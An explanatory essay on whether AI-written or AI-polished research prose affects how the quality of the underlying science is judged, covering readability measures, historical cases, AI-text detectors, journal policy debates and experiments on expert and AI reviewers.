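# Can AI-written research prose be separated from the quality of the science?

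## What is a paper's prose, and what is the quality of its science?

AI-written research prose is text in a scientific paper that a language model has produced or reworded. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Researchers had used spelling checkers and translation software for years, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write whole paragraphs on request. Some scientists regard the model as a better copy editor, with no bearing on what a paper is worth. Others reply that readers judge much of the science through the text, so changing how people produce the text also changes what readers can judge.

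Authors often post a paper first as a preprint, a version anyone can read online before peer review. They also submit it to a journal or conference, where an editor may reject it outright (desk rejection) or send it for peer review, in which a few specialists advise the editor on whether to publish. Reviewers work mostly from the manuscript and seldom repeat the experiment. They may therefore use careful writing as a signal, an easily seen feature that readers use to estimate one they cannot easily see.

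Prose quality is how well a text communicates, which includes whether it is clear, correct in its language, sensibly ordered and no longer than necessary. Fluency, which is narrower, is only how smoothly a text reads, whether or not its content is true. "The treatment lowered blood pressure in nine patients out of ten" is fluent even if the researchers never measured anybody's blood pressure. A fluent paper can also communicate badly, for instance by leaving the one number that readers need until page eleven.

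Scientific quality covers soundness, novelty and importance. A paper is sound if its methods and data support its claims, novel if nobody has shown its result before, and important if the result would change what other people think or do. A careful repeat of a famous experiment can be sound without being novel. A claim to have cured dementia would be novel and important, but worthless if its data were bad. Soundness is probably the hardest to judge from the page. A specialist can check the earlier literature to see whether a result is new, but can't learn from it whether the authors ran the experiment as they describe it.

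### Counting words and syllables

Researchers who want to compare the writing in thousands of papers need something that a computer can count. They often settle on writing complexity, meaning long sentences and long words, and measure it with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, devised in the 1940s:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

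A high Flesch reading-ease score means short words and short sentences. For a passage averaging 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word, the formula starts at 206.835 and subtracts 20.3 points for sentence length and 152.28 for word length, leaving about 34. The usual scale labels scores between 30 and 50 as difficult, suited to college students. Word length has the larger effect: an extra tenth of a syllable per word lowers the score by 8.46 points, about as much as eight extra words in every sentence. A biochemistry paper that has to use "phosphorylation" in every other line will score badly, however clear it is to other biochemists.

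The formula doesn't measure meaning. "The drug cured the mice" and "The drug killed the mice" both score about 117, and shuffling the words of either sentence doesn't change its score. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns in *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports* that readability formulas don't show whether readers know the words or whether the sentences are clear and cohesive. Different formulas can also place the same text several school grades apart.

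Writing can even become more complex and clearer at the same time. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, improve 3,000 paragraphs from 2022 computational linguistics papers. They used prompts that colleagues and students reported using on their own writing, such as a plain request to polish the text. The rewritten paragraphs had longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. Papers published after ChatGPT's release showed a similar shift, with "utilize" becoming more common relative to "use". Yet 20 specialists who rated a sample of the pairs found the rewritten versions more understandable overall, and more exciting. This was a pilot study with an old model, so the size of the effect may be different for 2026 models. The result still counts against treating a low Flesch score as a sign of unclear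 writing.

### Heegner's proof and Stapel's data

Long before language models, the quality of a paper's prose did not always match the soundness of its science. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way (12 is 2 × 2 × 3), but this can fail in larger number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class number of such a system measures how far unique factoring fails, and a class number of one means that factoring is unique. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss made conjectures about which systems built on the square root of a negative number have a given class number. By 1934 mathematicians knew of nine with class number one and had proved that there could be at most one more.

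Kurt Heegner ruled out a tenth imaginary quadratic field with class number one in *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952). Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, describes a private scholar who worked on electronics as well as mathematics and never held a university appointment. Bruno Schoeneberg, who reviewed the paper in 1954, reported that the proofs were unintelligible in several places. Birch (2004) writes in *Heegner Points* that the style was "amateurish and rather mystical" and that nobody tried very hard to understand the paper. Word spread that the proof had a gap. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls coming across the paper as a doctoral student in 1963, the same year a conference in Boulder reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong.

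Heegner died in 1965. A year later Harold Stark and Alan Baker each solved the problem, which led mathematicians to return to the 1952 paper. By the end of 1967 Bryan Birch had concluded that Heegner was right. Critics had often said that the proof relied on an unproved conjecture of Heinrich Weber, a claim Stark calls "absolutely false".

Presentation was only part of the trouble. Samuel Patterson, who wrote a second review of *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* in 2011, thinks that some of the scepticism was justified. Heegner was an outsider to the profession and used terms that were already going out of date. The paper also drew on older theory, much of it Weber's, that contained real errors, so mathematicians had reason to wonder how far they could trust it. Heegner also only hinted at some of the steps. This is partly a fault of the prose and partly a fault of the science, because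 a reader who cannot fill in a missing step cannot tell whether the proof is sound. Heegner's proof was sound, but for some fifteen years other mathematicians had little help from the text in confirming it.

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, had the opposite career. Leading journals published his papers, but much of the data did not exist. Young whistleblowers exposed the fraud in 2011, and three committees then examined everything he had published. Levelt and the other two committee chairs (2013) report that 55 of 137 publications were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud. None of the 70 co-authors or the many journal reviewers had suspected it. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), the committees blamed the late discovery in good part on a failure of science in the circles around Stapel.

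It is harder to establish how well written the papers were. Scientific American's *The quest for underlying order* (2013) quotes a *New York Times Magazine* interview in which Stapel said that editors preferred simple findings to messy ones. The magazine's reporter concluded that Stapel was soon "striving to write elegant articles", but the interview rests on the word of a confessed fabricator. The inquiry gives his account some support. According to a passage quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, reviewers often favoured an "interesting, elegant, concise and compelling story", possibly to the detriment of scientific diligence. Here "elegant" refers to the neatness of the findings as well as the wording. The writing did not hide everything, since Levelt notes that the neglect of scientific standards was plain to see in many of the published papers.

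Stapel's fraudulent papers differed slightly in wording from his genuine ones. *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2014) compared 24 fraudulent papers with 25 genuine ones, all with Stapel as first author. Words of certainty made up 0.49 percent of the fraudulent text and 0.34 percent of the genuine text, and softening words such as "somewhat" were rarer in the fraudulent papers. A statistical model using these and other features classified 71.4 percent of the papers correctly, against 51 percent by chance. It missed 7 of the 24 fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 7 of the 25 genuine ones, which is far too many errors to justify accusing an author based on the model alone.

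Stapel's case shows that good prose does not guarantee sound science, and Heegner's shows that sound science can come in poor prose. Neither case shows how often good prose and sound science go together. Good writing could still have been a fair but fallible guide to careful work before AI could produce it.

### Four steps of AI help

Authors use language models in their writing to very different degrees. The lightest use is correcting, where the model fixes spelling, grammar and punctuation. In polishing, the model rewords text that a person has already written, and the claims are meant to stay the same. Translating a finished manuscript also counts as polishing. In drafting, the model writes new passages from the author's notes, results or a prompt. In the heaviest use, the model generates the whole paper.

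The risk to the science grows as AI does more of the writing. Correcting a comma seldom changes a claim, but polishing can, for example by turning "may reduce mortality" into "reduces mortality". This is claim drift, an unintended change in the strength, scope or content of a claim during rewording. When AI drafts the text, there is no earlier human sentence to compare it with, so its reliability depends on the author vouching for it, which means checking each statement and taking responsibility for its truth. With a fully generated paper, it is possible that nobody has checked anything.

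The steps overlap. In one of their experiment's prompts, Miletić and Falk asked the model to improve the coherence of a text. A model can do that by reordering sentences, which is polishing, or by adding a "because" the author didn't intend, which is a little drafting.

Machine help with wording also predates ChatGPT. For *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained models to guess an author's native language from a paper's abstract, choosing among eight options, with American and British English counted separately. One model was right 73 percent of the time for papers from 2015 or earlier and 63 percent for papers from 2023 to 2025, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Most of the fall came in the middle period, after Google released its neural translation system in 2016, and the further drop after 2022 was too small to rule out chance. When the pair had recent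 language models rewrite the abstracts, the traces of native language faded more than they had over the whole period. The true native languages are estimates based on authors' names and affiliations. Still, the timing of the fall suggests that much of the smoothing of academic English was under way before ChatGPT.

### What an AI-text detector reports

An AI-text detector is software that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. Developers commonly build one by training a classifier on passages known to be written by people or by models, so that it can sort new passages by their wording. Other detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Watermarking requires the model's developer to build a hidden statistical pattern into the output. All of these methods produce a probability or percentage inferred from the finished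 text, not from a record of how the author worked.

Detectors miss some AI-written text and flag some text that a person wrote. The second error matters more when AI-written text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. If 2,000 of 10,000 submissions are AI-written, it flags 1,800 of them along with 160 human-written papers, so about one in twelve flagged papers is human-written. If only 200 are AI-written, it flags 180 of them and 196 human-written papers, so more than half of the flagged papers are human-written.

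Detectors' actual error rates vary with the kind of text. According to Miletić and Falk, detectors generally do well on passages written entirely by a model but still have major difficulty with text that a person and a model wrote together. This is a problem for journals because researchers mostly use models to improve their own writing, and a single paper tends to alternate between passages a model has edited and passages it hasn't. Researchers who read a lot of model-written English may also pick up its habits without using a model.

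Estimates for a whole field avoid some of this, because they don't require judging any single paper. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences written by people and 21 of every 1,000 written by a model. If it appears in 5 of every 1,000 sentences in a field's papers, a mixture of four-fifths human and one-fifth model text would account for it. Analysts combine many such words. Utami and Sasano report that Liang and colleagues examined 950,965 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 and estimated that model-modified content in computer science papers had reached 17.5 percent by the end of that period. A follow-up raised the estimate to 22 percent. The 2026 share is probably higher, because models have become much more capable. It is also harder to measure this way, because authors have learned to remove giveaway words such as "delve".

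All of these methods analyze only wording. A researcher could have a model choose the statistical test, write the analysis code and interpret the output, then write the paper themselves, and a detector would find no sign of AI. The same detector might attribute nearly the whole paper to AI if a researcher spent two years on fieldwork, wrote up the results in Portuguese and had a model translate them.

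## What is the argument that AI-written prose is a neutral aid, and what does it assume?

Some journal editors conclude that they should stop asking where a paper's sentences came from, because a paper with AI-written sentences may still report excellent research. In *Forget Plagiarism*, a November 2025 editorial in *Bioethics*, the bioethicists Savulescu and Schuklenk argue that for promoting knowledge, it matters how much useful knowledge a paper adds, not whether a model, a person or both together produced it. Since adding knowledge is the main goal of academic research, they think using a language model might even be morally required, so long as the use is ethical.

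Savulescu and Schuklenk treat credit as a separate matter. They would ask authors to state their own contributions in detail, because universities and funders have to decide whom to promote and pay. A paper can be very useful even if its author deserves little praise for it. The neutral-aid argument is only about how useful the paper is to readers who want to learn something.

Defenders seldom spell out every step. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

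1. A paper's findings are distinct from the words that report them.
2. When a model supplies or changes the words, the author's claims stay as they were.
3. Readers can judge the findings whatever the wording.
4. The author has done the thinking and answers for every sentence.

Therefore, who or what wrote the sentences does not affect the paper's worth.

Suppose a trial finds that blood pressure fell by 6 points in the treated group and by 2 in the control group. Those measurements exist before anybody writes about them, so many differently worded papers could report the same result. Having a model reword one of those papers therefore changes nothing that matters to a reader, if certain assumptions hold. The model has to preserve the 4-point difference and any caution expressed about it. Reviewers have to judge whether the trial supports the claim without being swayed by how smoothly the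 paper reads. Somebody also has to have considered whether anything other than the drug could explain the difference, and has to take the blame if the answer was wrong.

In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026), who has edited *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, argues that reviewers can assess whether an argument is sound but can't tell who really wrote the sentences. In double-anonymised review, where authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names, journals remove information about authors because it has no bearing on the merits of the work. He wants each paper to have a guarantor, a named person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who faces professional consequences if they are not. The guarantor may have let a model draft most of the paper, as long as they then reviewed, fact-checked and approved it.

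The law professor John McGinnis sets similar conditions in a working paper, *The Scholar's Telescope*, which Sag summarises in *The unwritten and the unread*. McGinnis holds that legal scholarship exists to improve public understanding of the law, and that a scholar's unaided labour is only a means to that end. He argues that the telescope let astronomers see further, and that AI can help scholars in the same way if they know how to supervise it. In his view, they must still verify their material claims, acknowledge their intellectual debts, and understand the judgments they publish.

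The philosopher Peter Singer drops the premise that the author did the thinking and asks for honesty about it instead. In a November 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, reposted online as Your Democracy's *why reject the best?*, he asks why a journal should reject an AI-generated article if the best available reviewers, human and AI, agree that it meets the journal's standard. Contributors would have to declare their roles, and he suggests "corresponding agent" for a person who only submitted the article and dealt with the editors. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, reports that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* had already knowingly published a mostly AI-written article in August 2026 to start a debate about what scholarship is.

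Singer limits his view to philosophy, the humanities and the social sciences, an important restriction. Most of these advocates work in philosophy or law, where a reviewer has the whole argument on the page and can look for errors in it. The reviewer of a drug trial, like Diederik Stapel's reviewers, has only the authors' account of what happened. But the idea that findings are distinct from their wording fits a drug trial much better than it fits the advocates' own fields, where changing a word may change the argument.

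### Editors, translators and the cost of English

Daniel Kodsi, who edits the *Philosophers' Magazine*, defends AI-supported writing on the grounds that writers have long relied on "external supports" such as teachers, editors, friends and style guides. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) quotes his defence in order to dispute it. The philosopher Kyle van Oosterum turns the precedent into a rule, which Weinberg (2026) restates more exactly in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*: an author may have a model perform a writing task if and only if the author may have a person perform it. Under this rule, a researcher may use a model to translate a paper or suggest cuts, because a translator or colleague may do the same work. Putting one's own name on a model's article without saying so is ruled out, as it is with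 a ghostwriter's. Some publishers already reason similarly. Cambridge University Press' *preparing your materials* asks people to declare AI-generated text just as they would declare a language-editing service.

One weakness of van Oosterum's rule is that it applies to each task separately. A human translator takes days and charges a fee, which limits how many papers anyone can have translated. According to Schuklenk, some authors now send *Bioethics* two or three article-length manuscripts a week. Each might pass the rule if the author acknowledged the help, but together they could leave the journal too little time to judge any of them properly.

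The case from fairness is better, because researchers have measured what writing in a foreign language costs. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, all of whom had published at least one English-language paper as first author. The gaps were large among people at the start of their careers:

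| Researchers with one English-language paper | Native English speakers | Non-native, moderate-proficiency countries | Non-native, low-proficiency countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a paper rejected because of its English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Often or always asked to improve the English during revision | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |
| Extra time to write a paper in English | baseline | 50.6% | 29.8% |
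| Extra time to read a paper in English | baseline | 46.6% | 90.8% |

The respondents estimated that they would need less time than native English speakers to write the same paper in their own language, so the extra hours come from English, not slower work. The writing gap closed later in their careers. Money also made a difference. Japanese researchers, from a rich country with low English proficiency, tended to pay professional editors. Researchers from Bangladesh and Nepal had neither a paid editor nor a friend check most of their papers. A doctoral student in Kathmandu may get copy editing for the first time from a language model.

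These are self-reports, and an editor who blamed the English may have had other reasons for rejecting a paper. The survey also excluded anyone who had never published in English, so it could understate the problem.

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI is bringing the wording of articles from non-English-speaking countries closer to that of American ones. The study covers 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author based in such a country. It counted an article as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a giveaway word whose use had at least quadrupled in that field. The team used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, then measured how close these were to the numbers for articles by purely American teams in the same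 field and year. After ChatGPT's release, the AI-assisted articles moved closer to the American ones than the other articles did. The shift was strongest for teams working within a single country whose language is far from English, and in lower-impact journals. However, the measure picks up subject matter as well as style, and it doesn't show whether editors now reject fewer of these papers.

The language barrier also poses a problem for the neutral-aid argument. According to the 2024 editorial *Science over language*, editors and reviewers often judge a study to be of lower scientific quality when its English falls short of native fluency. If so, they are not judging findings independently of wording, as the argument assumes they do. A defender can answer that bad English hides a study's quality and good English only reveals it. That may be right, but it requires that fluent prose never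 makes a weak study look better than it is. Researchers can test this by showing experts the same science in different prose.

The fairness argument also supports only some kinds of AI help. A Nepali ecologist who struggles to describe her findings in English has a reason to have a model correct, polish or translate her writing, but that difficulty gives her no reason to have it write a paper about something she never studied.

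### "Accept it if it is good"

The neutral-aid argument is usually that AI-written prose is fine as long as the research is good. Critics reply that the whole argument depends on that condition. Both sides accept that AI-written prose doesn't make good research any worse, but this doesn't help readers who can't check the research themselves and have been judging it by the prose.

The sentence has two readings. One is that editors should accept a good paper whoever wrote it. This rule is sound, since an editor who rejected the rule would have to turn away good papers because of their origin or accept bad ones because a person wrote them. But the rule doesn't include a way to find out which papers are good.

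Calling AI-written prose a neutral aid can also be a reassurance that it does no harm. That is a prediction about what will happen when thousands of authors use models, and someone can accept the rule for editors without accepting the prediction. It holds only if models don't change the claims, readers can judge the science without being swayed by the wording, and authors have done the thinking and checked the text.

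An invented example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 are sound, and its reviewers recommend 80 percent of the sound papers and 20 percent of the unsound ones. If the editors publish every recommended paper, the journal prints 240 sound papers and 140 unsound ones, so 63 percent of what it publishes is sound. Now suppose better prose makes the unsound papers more convincing, and reviewers recommend 30 percent of them. Under the same editorial rule, the journal publishes 240 sound papers and 210 unsound ones, and the sound share falls to 53 percent.

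*Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, 2026) most clearly states the rule for editors. Kevin Munger, a social scientist, helps run the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media*. In the two months before his December essay, he was asked to review three papers that he judged to be substantially AI-generated. All the journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each paper's disclosure was missing or incomplete. When he complained, the editors declined to act, and some told him that their publisher did not allow formal enforcement.

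Munger and his colleague Drew Dimmery propose that editors desk-reject bad AI-generated articles because they are bad, without having to mention AI. Munger guesses that sending a paper out for review takes an editor about 20 times as long as a desk rejection, not counting the reviewers' hours.

The editors of a special issue of Munger's own journal allow AI at every stage of producing a manuscript, and even assume authors will use it. Authors must verify and approve the outputs, which must "actually be good". The editors add that the prose is often bad when a standard model writes a full manuscript from one prompt. The management journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* instead regulates how authors use AI. Under its *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing*, authors may use AI to improve clarity and flow, but the editors discourage them from generating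 substantial portions of a manuscript, which they say borders on "ghostwriting". Enforcing that rule depends on authors being honest or on software that can catch those who aren't, whereas Munger's editors only have to look at the manuscript.

Munger accepts the rule for editors but does not offer the reassurance. He calls the failure to enforce disclosure policies catastrophic for the legitimacy of scholarship, and thinks that in the short term journals could plausibly run every article through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector.

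One of his grounds for desk-rejecting a paper is prose below the standards of academic research. This catches bad papers that are also badly written, but it would miss an unsound paper in good prose, and it might have thrown out Kurt Heegner's proof. It should also catch fewer bad papers as models learn to write better. The requirement that authors verify their outputs protects soundness more directly, but an editor can't tell from a manuscript whether they did.

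In an earlier essay, *Peer Review 2027*, about a workshop of social science editors, Munger argues that journals should allow authors to use AI because a ban would reward those who break it and AI use will always be difficult to detect for many tasks. But he says this can work only if the profession puts much more effort into evaluation. He raises the idea of submission fees and, more tentatively, caps on how many papers an author may submit. The editors' joint paper, also called *Peer Review 2027*, argues that people should do more of the evaluating as AI takes over other parts of research. Sag read 60 to 80 submissions to two law roundtables in a year and found only one to be pure AI slop, though many others showed signs of AI drafting. He thinks a paper's contribution becomes harder to evaluate as competent-sounding prose becomes easier to produce.

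### A wheat trial and a single prompt

Suppose a team in Henan tests a new fertiliser on 40 plots of wheat and finds that yields rise by 8 percent. They write the paper in Chinese, argue over it, correct it, and have a model translate it into English. The neutral-aid argument works well here because the team had recorded the yields and done their thinking before any of the English was written. A reviewer also has a better chance of judging the trial from a clear translation than from the team's own halting English.

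The weak point is the translation. Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, so the same phrase might become "the fertiliser raised yields" or "the fertiliser raises yields". The past tense describes one trial, while the present tense implies that the result holds for wheat in general. A human translator faces the same choice but can ring the authors and ask. If the authors read English poorly, they may not notice which tense the model used. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a journal hosted by a Paris university, doesn't require authors to disclose AI translation but holds them responsible for every word. That is hard for people who needed a translation in the first place. They can ask a bilingual colleague to read the result, or have a second model translate it back into Chinese and compare. Anybody who reads both languages can also settle a dispute about what the authors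 meant by checking the Chinese manuscript.

Suppose somebody asks a model to find public data on street lighting and crime, analyse them and write a paper, and then submits whatever comes back. The premise that the model leaves the author's claims unchanged does not apply, because the author had not made any claims or done the thinking. The paper could still be right, since current models can do real research, and if it is right and new, editors following the rule would accept it. Singer would publish it with the person's role declared. But a reviewer cannot tell from the text whether anybody checked the analysis, so the reassurance fails.

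Real cases tend to fall between these two. In *Adventures in using AI to write papers*, Wheeler (2026), a criminologist, describes using leftover credits on a $20 monthly subscription to have AI tools work on papers he had wanted to write for some time. He spent more than a day on only one of them, mostly because that paper's models ran for over ten hours and then failed. He chose the questions and knows the field, so he contributed much more than a stranger with one prompt would, but someone reading only the finished papers might not be able to tell.

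Schuklenk's guarantor could rescue even the street-lighting paper, because the person who typed the prompt can rerun the analysis, check every reference, correct the errors and then sign. That person would vouch for the paper after the writing instead of during it, but the paper would have had days of human attention before an editor saw it. But the signature would look the same if none of this had happened. Schuklenk objects to policing AI use partly because editors cannot verify what authors report about themselves. Editors also cannot verify that a guarantor checked the work.

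He does have an answer for some kinds of error. An invented reference stays in the published paper, where anybody can find it and hold the guarantor to account, whereas hidden use of a model may leave no trace. The threat of punishment should therefore discourage fake references. It will probably do less to prevent a badly chosen control variable, which few readers would notice and which the guarantor could pass off as an honest mistake.

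## Does better prose make experts rate the same science higher?

The neutral-aid argument assumes that readers can judge findings whatever the wording. To test this, researchers have to change a paper's wording without changing the study it reports. Comparing published papers can't isolate the effect of wording, because a careful team may both run better experiments and write better sentences. Very few researchers have run such a test with scientific papers and expert readers, and the two main attempts produced conflicting results.

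### Thirty economics papers in two versions

For *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) collected 30 unpublished papers from 22 economics PhD students at New Zealand universities, and the students got free editing in return. Only four of the students were native English speakers. Jan Feld is an economist, and Corinna Lines and Libby Ross work for a firm that helps organisations write more clearly.

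Two professional editors spent a combined six hours on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. One improved the structure, and the other then polished the sentences. Their guideline told them to prefer "use" to "utilize", to keep verbs close to their nouns, and to check that the abstract gave the research question, the method of answering it and the main findings. The students then checked that the edited version kept the original meaning. Eighteen writing experts, who didn't know about the editing, rated the edited papers as 0.6 standard deviations better written, or 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average.)

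Thirty economists at Australian universities and research institutions then judged the papers as research. All had PhDs and refereed for journals. Each read five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version, spending a median of 4.5 minutes per paper. They didn't know about the editing, and only six guessed afterwards that the project was about writing.

| Economists' judgement | Original papers | Change after editing |
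|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 0 to 10 | about 5.5 | +0.4 (0.2 standard deviations) |
| Chance of accepting it for a general conference | 58.8% | +8.4 points |
| Chance that a good journal publishes it | 33.1% | +4.1 points |
| Chance of desk-rejecting it as a journal editor | 47.7% | −5.1 points (could be chance) |

The percentages are estimates the economists gave on a slider, not decisions by a real committee. Still, the effects are large for six hours of editing. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a finding that having once been an editor's colleague raises an author's chance of avoiding desk rejection at one economics journal by 3.7 percentage points.

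They also suggest that editing is most useful for poorly written papers. Among the 15 papers with the worst original writing, editing raised the economists' quality rating by 0.29 standard deviations and the conference estimate by 11.1 points. Among the other 15, the gains were 0.12 standard deviations and 5.8 points, and neither was clearly different from zero. The suggestion is plausible, but the economists' ratings don't establish it, because gaps of this size between the two groups would turn up by chance more than a third of the time.

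The research also may not have stayed exactly the same. The guideline told editors to remove hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue" unless that would cause misunderstanding, and cutting a hedge can make a claim stronger. The students approved the edits, and Feld, the only economist on the team, stayed out of the editing. But students may be happy to approve stronger versions of their own claims, so part of the 0.2 could come from stronger claims rather than better writing.

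### Armstrong's easy versions

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School got the opposite result more than forty years earlier. His paper *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980) started from a hoax. In 1973 three researchers hired an actor to play "Dr. Fox", gave him a fictitious biography, and had him lecture on game theory in medical education to 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and social workers. The lecture was deliberate nonsense, but the audience rated it clear and stimulating. Armstrong suspected that academics also give authors more credit when their writing is hard to follow.

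He rewrote the conclusion sections of four management papers, one of them his own, with shorter words and sentences. For two of the sections, he also wrote a version that was harder to read. Thirty-two management professors and lecturers at three American universities each read one version of every passage, without the rest of the paper, and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

| Paper the passage came from | Easy version | Published version | Harder version |
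|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Kotler and Connor | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| Parkan and Warren | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The easy version scored lowest every time, but both harder versions scored below the published ones, so making a text more difficult didn't help. Armstrong concluded that academics don't appreciate clear communication, which is a broader claim than his results support. More than half of the total gap between the easy and published versions comes from a single passage, and he called the support for his hypothesis modest.

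The two experiments changed the text by very different amounts. Armstrong's rewriting lowered the average difficulty from about grade 15.5 to grade 9, on a formula that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. A management paper written at a fourteen-year-old's reading level may look to a professor like the work of an outsider. The New Zealand editors lowered the introductions only from grade 15.3 to 14.7 on a similar formula, which is still university level. They also improved aspects of the prose that these formulas don't measure, such as whether a reader can find the main point.

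Armstrong's readers also saw only conclusion sections, which can't show whether a study was competent, so tone may have counted for a lot. He removed "unnecessary" adverbs and adjectives, some of which may have been qualifications that made the writing sound careful, and he judged for himself whether the content had stayed the same. Feld and colleagues add that attitudes have changed since 1980, with governments now requiring officials to write plainly. Their experiment deserves more weight because it had 300 ratings of 30 whole papers, while Armstrong's had at most 128 ratings of four short passages. But his result is a warning that simplifying prose doesn't always improve it.

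### Processing fluency

Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information, could explain why wording affects how readers judge a text's claims and its author. Psychologists theorize that readers notice that a text is easy to read but not why, and treat the ease as a sign that its claims are true or its author is intelligent.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested this on Stanford students in five experiments. In the first, he took personal statements from applicants to graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (certain to reject) to 7 (certain to accept), the original essays averaged 0.67 and the rewritten ones −2.1. In the second, students read one of two translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Those who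 read the simpler one thought the author more intelligent, even when they knew he was Descartes. In the third, replacing long words with shorter ones in a sociology dissertation abstract raised the author's rated intelligence from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7.

Long words might make a text worse in other ways, so the fourth experiment kept the words the same and changed only the font. Students who read an essay in a cramped italic font rated the author's intelligence at 4.04, against 4.50 in Times New Roman. In the fifth, Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer that was low on toner. This time the harder-to-read copy got the better rating, 5.0 against 4.0. He argues that the students could see why the page was hard to read and overcorrected for it.

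The five experiments gave consistent results, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The samples ranged from 27 to 85 students. With an ordinary two-sided test, his reported statistics give p-values of about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.10 for the main effects in the first, second and fourth experiments, all above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The p-value for the third is almost exactly 0.05. Only the first experiment gave reliable evidence that long words lowered ratings by making the text harder to read.

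Related findings have not held up well. In 2010 Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people are more likely to believe concretely worded statements than abstract ones. Two replications with over 200 participants each found effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation, with margins of error that included zero. A 2007 study that Oppenheimer co-wrote reported that difficulty makes people reason more carefully, which would be a reason for reviewers to welcome rough prose. Aether Mug's blog post *Famous Cognitive Psychology Experiments that Failed to Replicate* lists that study among the failures. None of this refutes the idea that easy reading raises ratings, but the psychology alone is not a reliable basis for predicting what a journal referee will do.

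Oppenheimer doubted that his results would carry over to experts. Specialists read their own jargon easily, and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. That would fit Armstrong's study, in which professors rated the plainest texts lower.

### Expert readers and AI-edited abstracts

Human editors did the work in *Writing Matters*. Two later experiments used language models instead, though only on abstracts.

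In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 readers who knew machine learning, most with doctorates. The readers rated abstracts of papers from 2019 to 2022 in three versions: the original, one edited by a small open model (Llama 3.1 8B), and one the model wrote from the rest of the paper. Half the readers knew which version they were rating. The other half had to guess, and were right in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected by chance.

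AI editing did not increase trust among readers who didn't know the source. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the original abstracts 0.38, the edited ones 0.28 and the fully generated ones 0.51, and none of these ratings was reliably above neutral. Readers who knew the source rated all three higher. The clearest advantage for AI editing appeared only among these readers, who strongly preferred the edited abstracts when they could choose between the three. The originals all came from peer-reviewed papers, which may have left the model little to improve. This would fit the smaller gains for well-written papers in the economics experiment.

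Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked 297 people with training in computer science to edit abstracts for 45 published papers. Some edited the original abstract and others edited one that GPT-4o had written. Each participant earned a bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted an abstract chosen at random from those they had edited. The reviewers' decisions didn't depend on whether a person or a model had written the starting text.

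This doesn't contradict *Writing Matters*, because the reviewers compared the edited abstract with the published one and judged whether it did justice to the research, not how good the research was. Their answers are good evidence that a lightly edited AI abstract can describe a study about as well as a human one, but they provide little evidence about whether smoother prose makes a study look better than it is.

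### AI judges

Some reviewers now use a language model to write their reports, so one model may well judge a paper that another has polished. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLM-REVal* with 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. AI reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, read a simulated author reply and could then change their scores. A paper needed an average score of 6 to be accepted.

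A language model then reworded human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to keep the content, including the reported results. The more of a paper it reworded, the higher the scores. Papers that averaged 5.69 before rewording averaged 5.94 after the model reworded 40 percent of the text. A quarter of a point is small on a ten-point scale, but many papers score close to the acceptance threshold.

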